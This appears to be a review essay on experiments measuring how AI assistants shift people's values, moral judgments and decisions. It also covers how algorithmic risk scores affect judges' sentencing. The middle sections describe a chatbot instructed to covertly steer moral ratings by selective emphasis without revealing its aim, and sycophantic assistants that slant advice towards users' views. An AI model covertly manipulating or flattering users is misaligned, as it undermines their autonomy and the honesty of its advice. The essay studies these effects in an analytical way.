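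The three assistants moved people in nearly the same direction around the circle, within about 10 degrees of one another. These results are not independent, however, because all three comparisons use the same 50 people as the control group. If those 50 moved less than similar people usually do, all three shifts would look too large. The similarity between the assistants could also come as much from their shared instructions and dilemmas as from the models.

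Ratings of the assistant on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence, trustworthiness and response quality, did not predict whose value priorities had shifted. Together they accounted for 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which could be due to chance. The analysis included 150 people, so it could have missed a modest link. The control group rated their fixed text almost as favourably as the others rated their conversations.

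### How much had faded one task later

By the last round, the groups that had used an assistant differed from the control group by between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. But the margin of error, estimated from the middle round's p-values, is about 0.26 points either way, so half of the original effect could have remained for any one assistant.

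The control group also changed during the session. Rahman and colleagues report approximately how far and in what direction each group moved around the circle from its own starting score.

| Change since the first round | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the conversation or text | +0.55 | +0.52 | +0.45 | +0.11 |
| One task later | +0.32 | +0.32 | +0.18 | +0.21 |

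The groups that had used an assistant had therefore fallen only about halfway back to where they started. Roughly a third of the narrowing of the gap between them and the control group came from the control group's continuing rise. If giving advice and answering value questions gradually pushes everyone towards personal focus, the control group shows how far people would have moved anyway, and the effect of the conversation had largely disappeared. But if the control group was reacting slowly to the AI-written text, AI advice had a lasting effect on the control group as well as the assistant groups. A group with no exposure to AI would help show which explanation is right.

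Rahman and colleagues interpret the shift as a temporary *activation* of values. Something a person sees or hears can bring a value to mind, and the person then rates that value higher if asked about their values right away. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from lasting change in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of 25 experiments that tried to change people's values. They expect lasting change to be more likely when the experience is gradual and repeated. Most of the experiments tested only for immediate effects.

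The shift is an ordinary size for this kind of research. In one experiment that Russo and colleagues describe, bicultural participants in China looked at ten pictures associated with either Western or Chinese culture. The Western pictures increased the importance of personal values by 0.40 standard deviations, and the Chinese ones increased that of social values by 0.43. The pictures had these effects without naming any values, which weakens Rahman and colleagues' case that their own result is striking because the assistants' instructions named none.

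Some deliberate attempts to change values have had effects that lasted much longer. A 30-minute exercise, which included writing an essay on why it is important to help others, still had an effect of 0.43 standard deviations four weeks later. That experiment had 58 participants, and Russo and colleagues warn that failed experiments in this field may have gone unpublished.

People vary in how sharply they separate the values they care about most from the rest. Among people who had used an assistant, this variation shrank relative to the control group by 39% of its starting level, but the difference appeared only in the last round. Part of it came from greater variation in the control group. There was no sign that the assistant users' priorities had become more alike. The differences between people can therefore continue to change while the average returns towards its earlier level.

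### Was it the assistant or the extra thinking?

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who used an assistant spent a median of 3.7 minutes more on the middle round than the control group. They had to write at least five messages, while the control group only read. Thinking about values can change how people rate them, even without advice. In experiments that Russo and colleagues reviewed, participants who listed reasons why values such as helping others were or weren't important to them rated those values higher afterwards. The people who used an assistant might have changed their priorities just as much if they had spent the time writing notes to themselves instead.

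Unlike the control text, the conversations could also contain new material. An assistant could mention, for example, that a senior job would make the next promotion easier, even if the person facing the dilemma had never thought of it. Some of the shift might therefore reflect an argument or a new belief about careers, and not just the attention the assistant gave to considerations already in the dilemma.

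Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the overall effect of the interaction and cannot separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time and engagement. They call for control groups that spend as long on the task, and for experiments that vary these features one at a time. People who received more words from the assistant did not shift more, which is some evidence that the amount of text did not cause the shift, but little evidence about whether the time people spent thinking did.

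The overall effect matters to someone deciding whether people should use such an assistant, whatever causes it. A developer who wants to prevent the shift also needs to know its cause. Changing the replies could help if the shift comes from what the assistant emphasises, but a more balanced reply might make no difference if the shift comes from spending several extra minutes thinking about someone else's career.

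To explain the direction of the shift, Rahman and colleagues point to earlier audits in which commercial models expressed values typical of Western, educated and wealthy societies, which give more weight to achievement and independence. That could also explain why three companies' models had similar effects. But the analyses of the conversations compare wording and meaning, and don't measure how much of each reply concerned personal interests rather than other people.

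The dilemmas only partly explain why Self-Enhancement rose more than Openness to Change. The job offer involves pay and seniority, but the personal side of the other two dilemmas is mostly about a young adult's freedom to choose a career or leave home. In Schwartz's theory, that freedom belongs to Openness to Change. If the conversations had simply drawn attention to the personal side of each dilemma, Openness to Change should have risen at least as much as Self-Enhancement. Researchers could help explain why it didn't by counting how often the replies in the transcripts mentioned money, status and independence.

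### The advice was not scored

Participants' advice reused some of the wording from their conversations. The share of its content words that also appeared in the assistant's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for a participant's own conversation than for someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. Participants who talked with ChatGPT also gave advice that stayed closer to a single set of ideas. Advice from different participants did not become more alike.

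Rahman and colleagues did not score which action the advice favoured, so the experiment doesn't show that talking to an assistant made anyone more likely to tell the stranger to take the job, or that it changed anyone's decision. The researchers cite earlier work in which the values active at the moment of judgment best predicted choice. That makes an effect on decisions plausible, but the shift might have been too small to change what people recommended.

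The order of the tasks complicates this further, because participants wrote their advice before answering the questionnaire. Rahman and colleagues note that people tend to bring their views into line with what they have just written. If an assistant's emphasis led someone to advise taking the job, writing that advice might have raised their rating for success. The conversation would still be the original cause, but the decision would have changed before the values did. Coders who didn't know each participant's group could test this by sorting the 600 pieces of advice by whether they favoured the personal or the social side.

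The researchers gave participants other people's dilemmas instead of their own so that everyone would face the same conflict. They suggest that people might talk longer and disclose more when a dilemma is personal, which could make the effect larger or more lasting. The effect could also be smaller, because people may have firmer priorities about their own family than about a stranger's.

### Other conversations meant to be neutral

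There is little other evidence on whether neutral conversations change values. Rahman and colleagues cite *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* for the claim that an assistant told to stay neutral can still move preferences. In that study, 122 people discussed American defence spending with a chatbot told to be balanced. Their support for spending fell by an average of 0.25 points on an eight-point scale, a change that was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

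The study is weak support for the claim. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell whether their answers would have changed slightly without one. The study also measured support for only one policy, which can change when people's beliefs about the military budget change, even if their value priorities don't. Still, a chatbot that argued for cuts reduced support by 0.44 points, and the difference between its effect and the neutral chatbot's could be due to chance, so the neutral chatbot may also have influenced participants.

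*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments did so, and the changes lasted at least two weeks, while conversations with a control chatbot had no effect. According to Rahman and colleagues, the control conversations were about an unrelated topic, so they don't show what happens when a neutral assistant discusses the dilemma itself.

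### From a questionnaire to a weight

The portraits don't include amounts. A participant can say that someone who wants to be wealthy is "like me" without saying how many evenings with family they would give up for another $10,000 a year, so a rise of 0.43 points cannot be converted into a trade-off rate.

People answering the questionnaire also never have to choose between values. *On the Relative Importance of Personal Values* (Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues, 2015) points out that the usual instruments have people rate each value independently, and researchers calculate relative importance afterwards. A respondent can rate both wealth and caring for family at 6, although a real decision may force them to give up some of one for the other. Bilsky and colleagues instead used a computerised test that presented values in pairs. This measures relative importance more directly, but respondents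 still aren't told how much of each value is at stake.

People's general priorities can also differ from those they apply to a particular issue. Russo and colleagues describe a theory by Seligman and Katz that people's abstract values stay fairly stable, but people reorder their priorities when a specific issue comes up. In an experiment based on this idea, participants rated environmental protection and economic gain in a scenario where the two conflicted, and most people's ratings varied with the circumstances. An assistant could therefore change how someone weighs pay against family in one decision without changing their answers to questions about their general values.

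A questionnaire can miss a change in priorities that affects a decision, or detect a change that has no effect on the decision. It is most useful for testing whether a conversation affects priorities beyond the options under discussion. A researcher who needs the trade-off rate has to infer it from people's choices.

The timing of the questions matters for AI developers as well as researchers. *AI and My Values* (2026) used the same questionnaire to study whether language models can identify people's values from casual conversation. An assistant could use a profile of someone's values to tailor later advice, but Rahman and colleagues warn that a profile taken just after a conversation may partly reflect values that the conversation brought to mind. They suggest measuring values before the conversation or independently of the assistant, or asking again later.

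## Telling a change of weights from persuasion and from new information

The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured could have come from an argument, a new fact or the emphasis of the replies. To tell these influences apart, an investigator has to examine more than the decision the advice was about.

Suppose three people value each free evening hour a week at $2,000 of annual pay, and all three switch from Job B to Job A after talking to an assistant. The first heard a case for taking A. The second learned that A allows two days a week at home. The third read a reply that dwelt on pay, and now values each weekly hour at $1,333. An investigator then gives them a new choice that the assistant never discussed. Job C pays $8,000 more than Job D but leaves five fewer free evening hours a week, so it pays $1,600 for each hour given up. The first two people should choose D because they still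 value an hour at $2,000, while the third, whose weights have changed, should choose C.

Each kind of influence therefore leaves a different mark:

- **Persuasion** moves people towards the adviser's conclusion. If the adviser argues for the opposite conclusion, people move the other way.
- **New information** makes people more accurate where there is a right answer.
- **Reweighting** changes trade-off rates across many cases, including ones that nobody discussed.

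These signs can overlap. The argument that "a high salary gives you more freedom later" applies to Job C as well as Job A, and so does a general fact about how salaries grow. An investigator who finds a change in cases the AI did not discuss still has to check what people now believe and which arguments they heard.

### A chatbot with a target

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, published in April 2026, Teng and colleagues recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one of the acts, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. The researchers gave a chatbot a target that depended on each person's starting view.

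After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change their rating. It pushed for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was 5. For the other four acts, a control chatbot discussed neutral topics, such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the acts again.

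| | Before | After | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot pushed for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Control chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

People became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, in line with the chatbot's instructions. This indicates persuasion, because if the conversations had only made people care more about fairness, they should have become stricter about every unfair act. Ratings of how much punishment each person deserved changed little and inconsistently, which also suggests that people revised particular verdicts more than their general priorities.

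The differences between the second and third ratings could be due to chance, although the paper describes the effect as growing over the two weeks. The choice of targets is also a problem, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat a judgment.

Teng and colleagues checked for this drift by separating the control ratings that began above 5 from those that began below it. Immediately after the conversations, the chatbot had moved ratings significantly more than drift could explain. By the follow-up, the high control ratings had also fallen, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. This narrowed the gap between them, so some of the lasting leniency may be ordinary drift. Alternatively, leniency may have spread from the acts people had discussed to the ones they hadn't,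 which would be a sign of changed weights.

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. The researchers infer from this that participants were unaware of the persuasive intent. The evidence is indirect, because someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

The chatbot's instructions relied heavily on emphasizing some considerations over others. It was to bring up considerations such as foreseeable harm and the duties of a role to make a rating stricter, and situational pressure and reversible consequences to make it more lenient. It had to do this through questions and comparisons, without revealing which way it was pushing. Someone reading a single transcript might see only a thoughtful discussion that spent longer on some considerations than on others. The researchers can detect the persuasion in the results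 because they set the target and can check whether people moved towards it.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested how much a change of emphasis adds to persuasion when the recommendation stays the same. They asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, assigned without regard to the participant's own. For half the participants, the AI used the same evidence but tailored the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their values and circumstances.

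Of the participants who received this tailored emphasis, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the rest. Their odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking were about twice as high (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). They felt more influenced but didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. Investors can reasonably disagree about how much growth, price and risk should matter, so the emphasis may have worked by changing those weights. To find out, the researchers would have needed to see how participants ranked other stocks that the AI hadn't discussed.

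### Changing weights by arguing

Emphasis can be used to persuade, and arguments can also change the weight people give to competing values. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots that reasoned from opposing moral principles. One used *deontology*, which judges acts by whether they follow moral rules, such as not harming people. The other used *utilitarianism*, which judges acts by their effect on everyone's overall well-being.

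In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all the dilemmas alone once more.

In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act has a large benefit, so the two principles conflict. The other ten describe similar acts with less benefit, and both principles reject them. A method called *process dissociation* uses the two sets to estimate how strongly each principle influences someone. If C is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the principles agree, and I is the share they reject when the principles conflict, then

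U = C − I

D = I / (1 − U)

U is the person's utilitarian inclination and D is their deontological one. Suppose someone rejects 8 of the 10 acts on which the principles agree and 6 of the 10 on which they conflict. U is 0.2 and D is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the person later rejects 9 and 3, U rises to 0.6 while D stays at 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. By this method, the whole change reflects greater concern for outcomes, with no loss of concern about harm.

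The table gives average scores in the experiment, on a standardised scale.

| Chatbot and inclination | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological chatbot: deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological chatbot: utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian chatbot: deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian chatbot: utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

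Each chatbot raised the inclination that matched its principle by about one standard deviation, and roughly three quarters of the rise remained two weeks later. Neither chatbot significantly changed the other inclination.

These scores could reflect either changes in weights or persuasion about individual cases. People judged the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so someone who accepted and remembered the chatbot's verdict on each one would get a similar score without adopting its principle.

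The second experiment included cases that the chatbots had never discussed. Lyu and colleagues assigned 274 Americans to one of the chatbots or to a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with each of 11 proposed policies and how likely they were to vote for it. The policies included freedom of choice on abortion, compulsory organ donation, the death penalty and a ban on most private gun ownership.

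The deontological chatbot increased people's deontological inclination, and people with a stronger inclination supported the policies less. Lyu and colleagues combined these relationships to estimate the chatbot's indirect effect on support for each policy. The effect was negative for voting intentions on all 11 policies and for agreement with ten of them, mostly by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The policies appeal to different political camps, so the pattern doesn't look like persuasion towards one side. The researchers suggest that supporting a new policy feels like taking part in an act that might break a moral rule, while keeping the present one does not.

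This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that weights changed, but the evidence is limited. Random assignment shows that the chatbot changed people's judgments of the dilemmas, but not that those judgments caused their views on policy, since cautious people might both reject harmful acts and distrust new policies. The indirect effect through one inclination may also differ from the chatbot's overall effect, because the chatbot also lowered people's utilitarian inclination, which could have separately influenced their support. Comparing average support for each policy between the randomly assigned groups would be a more direct test.

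The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable indirect effect on support for any policy, although it changed people's judgments of the dilemmas by nearly as much. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this. Two people who care more about outcomes can still disagree about compulsory vaccination if they expect different outcomes from it. Average support for a policy may therefore stay the same even when weights have changed. A better test would vary the number of lives a policy saves and measure whether people's support responds more strongly to that number than before.

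The experiments make it hard to separate persuasion from a change of weights, because the chatbots argued for their principles. Their arguments seem to have changed how much weight people give to rules relative to outcomes. Such a change wouldn't count as reweighting, because it came from arguments. If people judge undiscussed cases differently afterward, that is evidence that their weights changed, but an investigator needs to know what the adviser argued to work out why.

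### Better answers from slanted advice

Tasks with right answers help to test for new information. In the experiment that the economists Conlon and Schwardmann describe in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,500 participants each did ten of 30 tasks. Seven tasks were objective, such as estimating a tax bill. The researchers classed the other 23 as subjective, including deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger and how much to invest in a fund.

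Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to an assistant for up to four minutes. The ordinary assistant had a 29-point bias towards considerations that supported the user, which could have pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected that result.

The conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a conversation, the two sides' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The conversations reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, with each side accounting for about half of the reduction.

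In the seven objective tasks, the assistant also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which is a sign that people gained new information. Across all the tasks, choices converged more after conversations in which the assistant stated more facts. They didn't converge more after longer conversations, which is some evidence that extra thinking time didn't cause the convergence. These two findings are correlations, since the researchers didn't assign people to hear more facts or talk for longer.

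### Users who allow for the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a model in which users expect the assistant to slant its advice towards their views, and correct for it. Suppose two people are deciding how much of $100 to invest in a fund. One thinks $60 is best and the other thinks $40. The evidence points to $50, but the assistant slants its advice by $5 towards each user's view, so it suggests $55 to the first and $45 to the second. If both users expect a slant of $5, they can work out that the evidence points to $50. If they then give equal weight to their own view and the corrected advice, they invest $55 and $45, which halves the gap between them.

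In general, the model gives

change in gap = w × [2 × (slant − expected slant) − original gap]

where w is the weight users put on the corrected advice, from 0 to 1. With w at 0.5, the example gives these results.

| Users' situation | Slant | Expected slant | Final choices | Gap, from $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They expect the true slant | $5 | $5 | $55.00 and $45.00 | $10 |
| They expect no slant | $5 | $0 | $57.50 and $42.50 | $15 |
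| The slant is larger than they expect | $12 | $5 | $58.50 and $41.50 | $17 |

The experimental results fit this pattern. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a more sycophantic assistant, which was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when the consideration supported the user. This assistant reduced the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. With the ordinary assistant, people who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.29 standard deviations and less frequent users by 0.07. The model predicts this difference if frequent users know better what to expect.

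However, the results don't prove that users correct for slant. In the example, users who expect no slant still move closer together, as the model predicts whenever the slant is less than half the original gap. Frequent users may also converge more because they trust AI advice and give it more weight, which would fit with their rating the conversations as more useful.

### Weights in tasks without a right answer

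The model assumes that both users are looking for the same best answer. That makes sense for a tax bill, but less so for a gift to a stranger, because two people can know the same facts and reasonably give different amounts. If an assistant makes their gifts more similar, it might have informed them, persuaded them towards a compromise or changed how much they care about the stranger's gain relative to their own.

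Convergence can't distinguish these explanations, and it didn't differ significantly between objective and subjective tasks. In the giving task, the researchers' list of considerations that the assistant might raise included both facts (the stranger would receive double the amount sent) and appeals to values (people should treat others as they would like to be treated). Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that considerations may have worked by drawing attention to features of the problem that people would otherwise have neglected. That could be a change in salience, which would be a form of reweighting.

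People also became more confident that their choices in the subjective tasks were the best ones for them. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that people had learned something useful. But the more sycophantic assistant raised confidence more, by 0.20 standard deviations compared with 0.13, without bringing choices significantly closer together, so higher confidence is weak evidence of new information.

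Some changes in weights would not affect convergence. If an assistant led generous and selfish people alike to give 30 cents less, the gap between them would stay the same. The shift towards personal values after non-directive conversations was a shared shift of this kind. To detect such a shift in the giving task, researchers could vary how much the stranger gains from each dollar given and measure how much people give at each rate, with and without advice.

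### Advice that left donations about the same

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied a similar trade-off between personal gain and helping others. Participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without advice. The researchers told them that the winner's split would be paid out in real money. The final sample was 572 people, of whom about 423 made a donation decision and the rest acted as advisers.

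The average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, even though participants found the AI much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers.

The study could have missed an effect large enough to matter. People who had AI advice gave £4.60 less than those who had none, and the published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. A comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about £8, roughly a quarter of the average donation without advice, but it could easily miss a £5 fall. In the paper's Bayesian analysis, the data were only 2.4 times as likely if AI advice had no effect as if it had one, which is weak support for no effect.

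People who received advice also stated a provisional donation before the conversation, while the control group went straight to a final decision. Someone who has already named an amount may be inclined to stick to it, which could have reduced the influence of the advice.

The experiment was also unlikely to show signs of persuasion, because the AI was not assigned a conclusion to argue for. When Maier and colleagues asked the model how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount to users, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The AI seems to have adapted to what users wanted instead of arguing for its own answer.

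Even an average effect of exactly zero would not rule out a change of weights, because advice might make some people care more about the charity and others more about keeping the money.

### The marks and the studies that show them

| Kind of influence | Mark | Study that shows it | What else could produce the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | People move towards the conclusion set for the adviser | Teng and colleagues, ratings of immoral acts; Rahman, Cowan and Desai, stock rankings | Drift towards the middle of the scale, if the target lies there |
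| New information | Errors fall where there is a right answer | *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, seven objective tasks | More careful thinking during the conversation |
| Change of weights | Trade-offs change in cases nobody discussed | Lyu and colleagues, in part: indirect effects of the deontological chatbot on policy views | A general fact that applies to the new cases; caution about new policies |
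| Not yet clear | People with opposite leanings choose more similarly | *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 23 subjective tasks | Any of the three kinds of influence |
| None detected | The average decision stays about the same | Maier and colleagues, donations | An effect too small to detect, or opposite changes that cancel out |

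## What judges and caseworkers do with risk scores

Unlike the lay participants in Green and Chen's experiments, judges and child welfare caseworkers have professional training and legal rules about what to weigh against risk, and they have worked with risk scores for years. The scores change some of their decisions, but judges and caseworkers often hold on to priorities that the scores leave out. When a decision does change, it is harder to tell whether the score changed the person's beliefs about the risk or the weight they gave it against other values, because court and agency records rarely include the decision-maker's own estimate of risk.

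### When a score counts youth as a danger

A defendant's youth gives a judge reason for both leniency and severity. Young people are more impulsive and less mature, so courts often treat them as less to blame, but they are also more likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* that a judge who knows both facts can balance them, and that a risk score makes this harder. The score counts youth only as a risk factor, and the judge usually can't see how much of the score comes from age.

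Stevenson and Slobogin analysed the risk scores that COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, gave 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Age alone accounted for 57% of the variation in scores for violent reoffending, while the current charge and criminal history together accounted for about 20%. Some of the 57% may come from things that go with being young, such as unemployment. On average, 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds.

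The paper describes two hypothetical defendants who could easily get the same score. James is 18 and is charged with possessing marijuana. He has another marijuana possession charge pending and has missed court once. Carl is 40, is charged with aggravated assault, and has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. A judge who sees "high risk" on both files may not realise that James got the label mostly because of his age.

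Suppose a judge without a risk score takes six months off a sentence because the defendant is young and adds three because young people reoffend more, so youth shortens the sentence by three months overall. Now suppose a tool labels the defendant high risk, mainly because of age, and the judge adds nine months for risk instead of three. Youth now lengthens the sentence by three months, although the judge still takes six months off for it.

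That reversal can happen without any change in weights. The judge may have learned that young people reoffend more often than the judge had thought. The judge may be counting age twice, once directly and once through the risk label, as the investors in Bauer and colleagues' study did with competitiveness. Or the judge may read "high risk" as a sign of bad character, which is a mistaken belief about blame. Stevenson and Slobogin worry most about the last possibility, because youth would then increase blame when it ought to reduce it.

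### Two experiments with written cases

*Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (Starr, 2014) describes the experiment with law students mentioned earlier. The 83 students sentenced two men for stealing $100,000 worth of jewellery. Robert, a married executive, had stolen from his company's shops over a long period and replaced the jewels with fakes. William, an unemployed 21-year-old with a drinking problem, had grabbed items from an open display case on impulse. A student who cared mainly about blame might punish Robert more, while one who cared mainly about future crime might punish William more. About half the students also read risk scores, which rated Robert low and William moderate to high.

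| Who got the longer sentence | No score (43 students) | Score shown (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Robert | 17 (39.5%) | 8 (20.0%) |
| Neither | 13 (30.2%) | 9 (22.5%) |
| William | 13 (30.2%) | 23 (57.5%) |

The score lengthened William's sentence relative to Robert's by about 20 months (the average sentence was five years). Starr interprets this to mean that the score led at least some students to emphasize reoffending more. That is plausible, since they had all read the same facts about both men. But someone can know that William drinks and has no job without knowing how much this raises the chance of another crime. Starr reports no measure of how risky the students thought each man was, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from changes in their estimates of the risk and how much from changes in the weight they gave it. Starr also warns that the study was small and that judges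 may be less suggestible than students.

Starr gives a reason to expect the same of judges. They know that predicting crime is difficult, so they may discount their own predictions, but a score that looks scientific may persuade them to rely on prediction more. This could be a change in their beliefs about defendants rather than in the weight they give to competing values. A judge who distrusts their own hunches will treat most defendants as roughly average risks. With a score they trust, the same judge might put one defendant's risk at 20% and another's at 60%, and sentence them accordingly.

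In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges with sentencing experience one of four versions of a case and asked them to choose probation, jail or prison. The defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and the case either included risk assessment information or didn't. The information made judges less likely to lock up the affluent defendant and more likely to lock up the poor one.

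Poverty, like youth, can both reduce blame and raise predicted risk. Skeem and colleagues suggest that the assessment led judges to think about risk, and so to treat poverty as a reason for severity rather than leniency. A simple change in beliefs explains this result less well than it explains Starr's, because the assessment moved the two defendants' sentences in opposite directions. If judges already thought the poor defendant was riskier, giving them the same assessment of both defendants should have brought their estimates of risk, and therefore the sentences, closer together.

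The assessment might still have worked by changing judges' beliefs, for instance by convincing them that poverty predicts crime more strongly than they had assumed. It might also have brought negative stereotypes of poor people to mind. The judges' sentencing decisions alone can't rule out either possibility, but this is the best evidence from practising judges that a score can change whether an attribute such as poverty counts for or against a defendant.

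### Virginia's tick box

In studies that use short written cases, judges know that nobody will go to prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines real sentences in Virginia. In 2002 the state began giving risk scores to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences if its voluntary sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. It wanted to give the lowest-risk quarter lighter sentences, such as probation or a shorter jail term.

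In Virginia, the judge received a form with the guideline sentence and, below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A probation officer or prosecutor ticked the box if the defendant's score was below a cut-off. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult added only nine. In a survey that Stevenson and Slobogin cite, 29% of the state's judges said they were very familiar with the tool.

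To find out whether judges paid attention to the box, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off would have to come from the tick. Defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

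The jump could mean that judges followed the tick as a recommendation, or that they used it as information about risk. Two people one point apart pose almost the same risk, but a judge who looks only at the box doesn't know how close their scores are and could sensibly conclude that the person with the tick is safer.

The researchers also compared sentences before and after 2002, using defendants who weren't eligible for a score to account for changes that affected everyone. Sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest. Overall use of jail and prison for eligible defendants stayed the same. Judges had treated a missing tick as a reason for a harsher sentence, although the state meant the tool only to make sentences lighter.

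### Mercy for the young survived

Judges followed 44% of the tool's recommendations for a lighter sentence, and defendants' age partly explains when they departed from it. Among defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older ones to receive a lighter sentence. That is a large difference, given that judges gave lighter sentences to only 16% of people the tool had not recommended for one. Judges were also more lenient to women and people without jobs.

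Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool, and compared the result with what they did.

| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older ones | Actual | If judges had always followed the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +45% to +53% |

Judges' leniency to young defendants looks like mercy rather than a correction of the tool's mistakes. To test whether judges departed from the tool because they could predict reoffending better than it could, the researchers built a second risk score with a more flexible statistical model and more detail about defendants' criminal records. This score did not predict which defendants judges would treat more leniently than others with the same official score. The half of judges who responded most strongly to the tick box limited its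 effect on young people about as much as judges in general did.

This is the strongest field evidence that professionals can keep their own priorities when given a risk score. The judges responded to the tool, but they were still lenient toward young defendants, whom it rated as higher risk because of their age. The law supports them, since American courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence.

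Sentencing still shifted somewhat against young defendants, and the data can't show why. Judges may have learned that young people reoffend more than they had thought, or they may have given youth less weight as an excuse. Stevenson and Doleac would have needed the judges' own estimates of risk to separate these explanations. They also had no scores for people sentenced before 2002, so they couldn't compare how judges treated young defendants of the same measured risk before and after the change. Many sentences came from plea bargains, so they reflect prosecutors' priorities as well as judges'.

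In the version they published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. In the 2019 version, their main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years, although most other measures of reoffending showed no clear change. Leniency toward young people is part of the explanation, because a court can't prevent much crime by locking up the riskiest people if it is reluctant to lock up the young. A court that values mercy for young people may accept preventing less crime. Another reason is that reoffending is hard to predict. The tool's scores accounted for less than 2% of the variation in who reoffended.

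The tick box also lost influence with repeated use. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it could have been zero. Judges gave lighter sentences to 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35–40% in the later ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the novelty wore off, or that judges tried the tool and didn't find it useful. Value drift would instead have made the effect persist or grow.

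### A score as cover

Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offences in 2001. A high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and no score lowered it. Yet after Virginia introduced it, sentences for rape became about 24% shorter on average, and the chance of jail or prison fell by five percentage points.

Stevenson and Doleac favour an explanation that several judges had given them. A judge who is lenient to someone who then reoffends may face a public outcry, but can cite a low score in defence of the decision. On this account, the judge cares about safety and liberty as much as before but is less influenced by fear of blame. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that judges learned from the tool that these defendants were less dangerous than they had believed, because it only ranked defendants against one another and gave no probability of reoffending.

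Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges who decide on pretrial release in four large American courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. One judge, given the pseudonym Judge Hall, admitted to deliberately citing a low score when a victim wanted the defendant locked up and Hall did not. Judges who disagreed with a score often used the word "despite" when mentioning it and gave their own assessment of the case.

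Judges disagreed with both high and low risk scores. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old who had a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score reflected a long criminal history. In a hearing that Esthappan watched, Garcia also detained a low-scoring defendant whose gun had an extended magazine, which the score did not take into account.

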